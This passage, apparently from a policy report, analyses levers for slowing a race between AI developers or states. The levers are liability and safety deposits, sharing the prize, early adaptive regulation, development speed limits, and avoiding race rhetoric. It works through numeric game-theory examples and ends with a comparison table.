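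The case for letting developers refuse also depends on who would suffer from a disaster. If an unsafe developer can harm everyone, letting it opt out puts others at risk, and a rival that drops its own precautions in response adds to that risk.

### Liability and sharing the prize

In Tan's model, the fear of catastrophe does not delay deployment, because a catastrophe harms the state that waits as well as the one that deploys. Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the deploying state. With the values used earlier, a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and does 100 in damage to each state. States then rush to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, although deployment benefits the two states together only above 62.5. A liability of 100 for an unsafe deployment raises the 12.5 threshold to 37.5, and a liability of 200 raises it to 62.5. For the two thresholds to match, the liability has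 to be 2D, twice the damage to one state, because the catastrophe harms both.

Tan says that this eliminates the suicide region, in which states deploy despite expecting a loss. That is true only if the loss is counted jointly for both states. The liability also raises the deploying state's own break-even value, from 37.5 to 87.5 in this example. Between 62.5 and 87.5, a state would still deploy at an expected loss to itself to avoid being second.

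No one could collect the money after an existential catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers deposit it in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. He concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit still delays deployment and that the full rule could apply to lesser disasters. Because the loss would be certain, a deposit of 40 would deter a state in the example as much as a 20% chance of losing 200. But a state that expected permanent dominance might accept losing the deposit. The proposal also needs an authority that can take money from the developer, which is easier to imagine for companies in one country than for the United States and China.

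Sharing the prize reduces the reward for coming first. Tan finds that deployment waits until it benefits both states together if the follower's share is at least

S = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D]

where π is the chance that the AGI is safe and I is the cost of deployment. This comes to 40% in the example, where I is 10. If D doubles to 200, the share rises to 44%, and it never exceeds half, however terrible the catastrophe. The liability, by contrast, grows without limit as D grows.

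One way to share the prize is a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Han and colleagues point out that this would require substantial legal arrangements. A harder problem is that the winner might become too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise. If its rival expects that, the clause won't slow the race.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues base their advice on how governments handle other complex systems, rather than on a model of payoffs. They propose three principles: early and scalable action, adaptive rules, and risk thresholds that allow for incomplete evidence.

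The main example of early action is a pandemic. Closing borders works best before a virus has spread, when officials know least about it, so the case for closing them can weaken even as the evidence improves. Action must also be broad enough. If many banks use the same flawed trading program, human inspectors may be unable to check every bank, so automated oversight may be necessary despite its risks.

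Adaptive rules change as regulators learn. Kolt and colleagues examined American, Chinese and European frameworks and found that all of them allow for changes but do not specify what information should prompt them. For example, it is unclear what the European Union would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness can be an advantage, because nobody can foresee every situation. On thresholds for changing the rules, they suggest that regulators might tighten safety standards after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, without waiting for the final results.

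One objection to this advice is that it gives regulators no threshold for acting. A regulator told to intervene early on incomplete evidence could justify stopping almost any new system. Kolt and colleagues leave the practical thresholds to future work, but they give a reason to lean towards early action under deep uncertainty. If harm spreads through connected systems, the damage from delay multiplies, while the burden of precautions often only adds up.

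Suppose new safeguards cost 1 and prevent all harm if adopted now. If the system is faulty, the harm is 2 today and doubles every month. Waiting four months for a full study would let the harm reach 32, so acting now is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 3%. If the study took one month, the harm would reach only 4, and the chance would have to be above 25% to justify acting now. The argument therefore gives a rule for when to act, but using it requires rough estimates of how likely the fault is and how fast the harm would spread.

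The cost of precautions can also compound. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits grow exponentially with capability, so a firm that slows down alone loses more the longer it waits. Kolt's argument is therefore stronger for a rule that binds every developer than for precautions taken by one firm.

Vague rules are also harmful in a race. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds was wide. Regulators can't remove the uncertainty about where AI becomes dangerous, but they can set an exact legal limit, attach a penalty to crossing it and review it on a fixed date. Developers would then know where the rule applies, and regulators could still adapt it.

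### Making the research loop visible, and slowing it

Embedded evaluators could check companies' own figures on how much AI speeds up their research, and a law could require every leading developer to publish an index like Anthropic's. Such an index does not measure speed, so regulators would also need to know how long each generation of models takes to develop, how much more capable it is than the last, and how many more chips and staff went into it.

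Ord's theorem implies that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would rule out a finite-time singularity. But the wait would not limit how much each generation improves, and developers that had to wait might make each improvement larger. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds would limit the size of each improvement, but they depend on a measure that all companies can apply in the same way.

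A speed limit can help even if it lets development run ahead of safety. In the example above from Fudenberg and Koh's model, full speed is 1 and safety advances at 0.5. A law capping both firms at 0.75 would halve the extra capability a firm could gain by breaking the pace. It would also halve the two cutoffs, from 0.02 and 0.04 to 0.01 and 0.02. Racing and pacing were both equilibria at a constant hazard of 0.03, but under the cap, racing at the permitted speed would no longer be one.

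The limit works only if it binds both firms. If one obeys while the other keeps going at full speed, the faster firm determines the danger and the slower one only loses business. Exempting safety research, as Anthropic does in its own waiting rule, should help because faster safety progress also lowers the cutoffs. But some safety research makes models more useful, so companies would have an incentive to label capability work as safety research.

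### Does talking about a race make it worse?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that describing AI development as a race can itself be dangerous. Han and colleagues say that belief in a race can lead developers to cut corners, whether or not the race is real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. It also says that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of falling behind competitors.

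The stag hunt shows how this could happen. With the payoffs used at the start of this report, a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If constant talk of a race lowers its estimate from 70% to 60%, it starts racing, and the prediction of a race comes true. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the talk would make no difference, because both sides race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is always the better choice, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

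One reply is that the rivalry exists whether or not anyone mentions it, and people cannot change incentives they refuse to describe. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote about competitive pressure to ask for help in slowing down. The effect probably depends largely on what the speaker says about the rival. Telling a government that its rival will never stop removes its reason to hold back, whereas telling it that both sides would prefer to stop together might encourage talks.

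There is almost no evidence on the size of the effect. Fernández Domingos and Han told all their players that they were competing for technological supremacy, so nobody knows how the players would have behaved without that description. Pham and colleagues varied the description. Their small language model was least reckless when the prompt described a technology race, but it understood the game poorly. Researchers could run a better test by giving two groups the same payoffs and telling only one that it was in a race.

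### The levers compared

The last column lists evidence from outside the models, most of which is indirect.

| Lever | Models for | Models against | Deciding assumption | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal internal progress | Fudenberg and Koh | Armstrong and colleagues; Tan, close to deployment | Developers can still respond to what they learn | Teams in Intelligence Rising often cheated secretly on agreements |
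| Have fewer developers | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Armstrong and colleagues | None on catastrophe, but power becomes concentrated | Total resources stay the same | None |
| Limit computing power | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, on one side of the critical market size | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, on the other side | Whether reaching AGI is worthwhile for a firm | None |
| Punish unsafe work | Han and colleagues, in the dilemma zone | Han and colleagues, at low risk | Whom a disaster harms | Players in the race experiment were no safer at a 90% risk of loss than at 60% |
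| Reward safe work | Han and colleagues, when the risk is unknown | None, but the effect is often weak | Rewards add more speed than they cost | None from an AI race |
| Enforce voluntary promises | Han and colleagues | None, but promises fail without penalties | Others can see and punish a breach | In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, 98% kept their pledges with a known threshold and 18% with the widest range |
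| Impose liability | Tan | None, but Tan doubts it is enough alone | Someone can collect the money | California has sued OpenAI, with no known effect on the race |
| Share the prize | Tan | None | The winner keeps its promise | Facilitators of Intelligence Rising considered guarantees of independence critical |
| Act early and adapt | None; Kolt and colleagues argue by analogy | Fudenberg and Koh, if one firm must slow down alone | Harm grows faster than the cost of precautions | Pandemic measures |
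| Limit the speed of development | Fudenberg and Koh; Ord | Fudenberg and Koh, if only one firm obeys | The limit binds every leading developer | Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short and too recent to judge |
| Avoid race rhetoric | The stag hunt | The prisoner's dilemma, where it has no effect | Restraint depends on trust | One small language model, with the opposite result |
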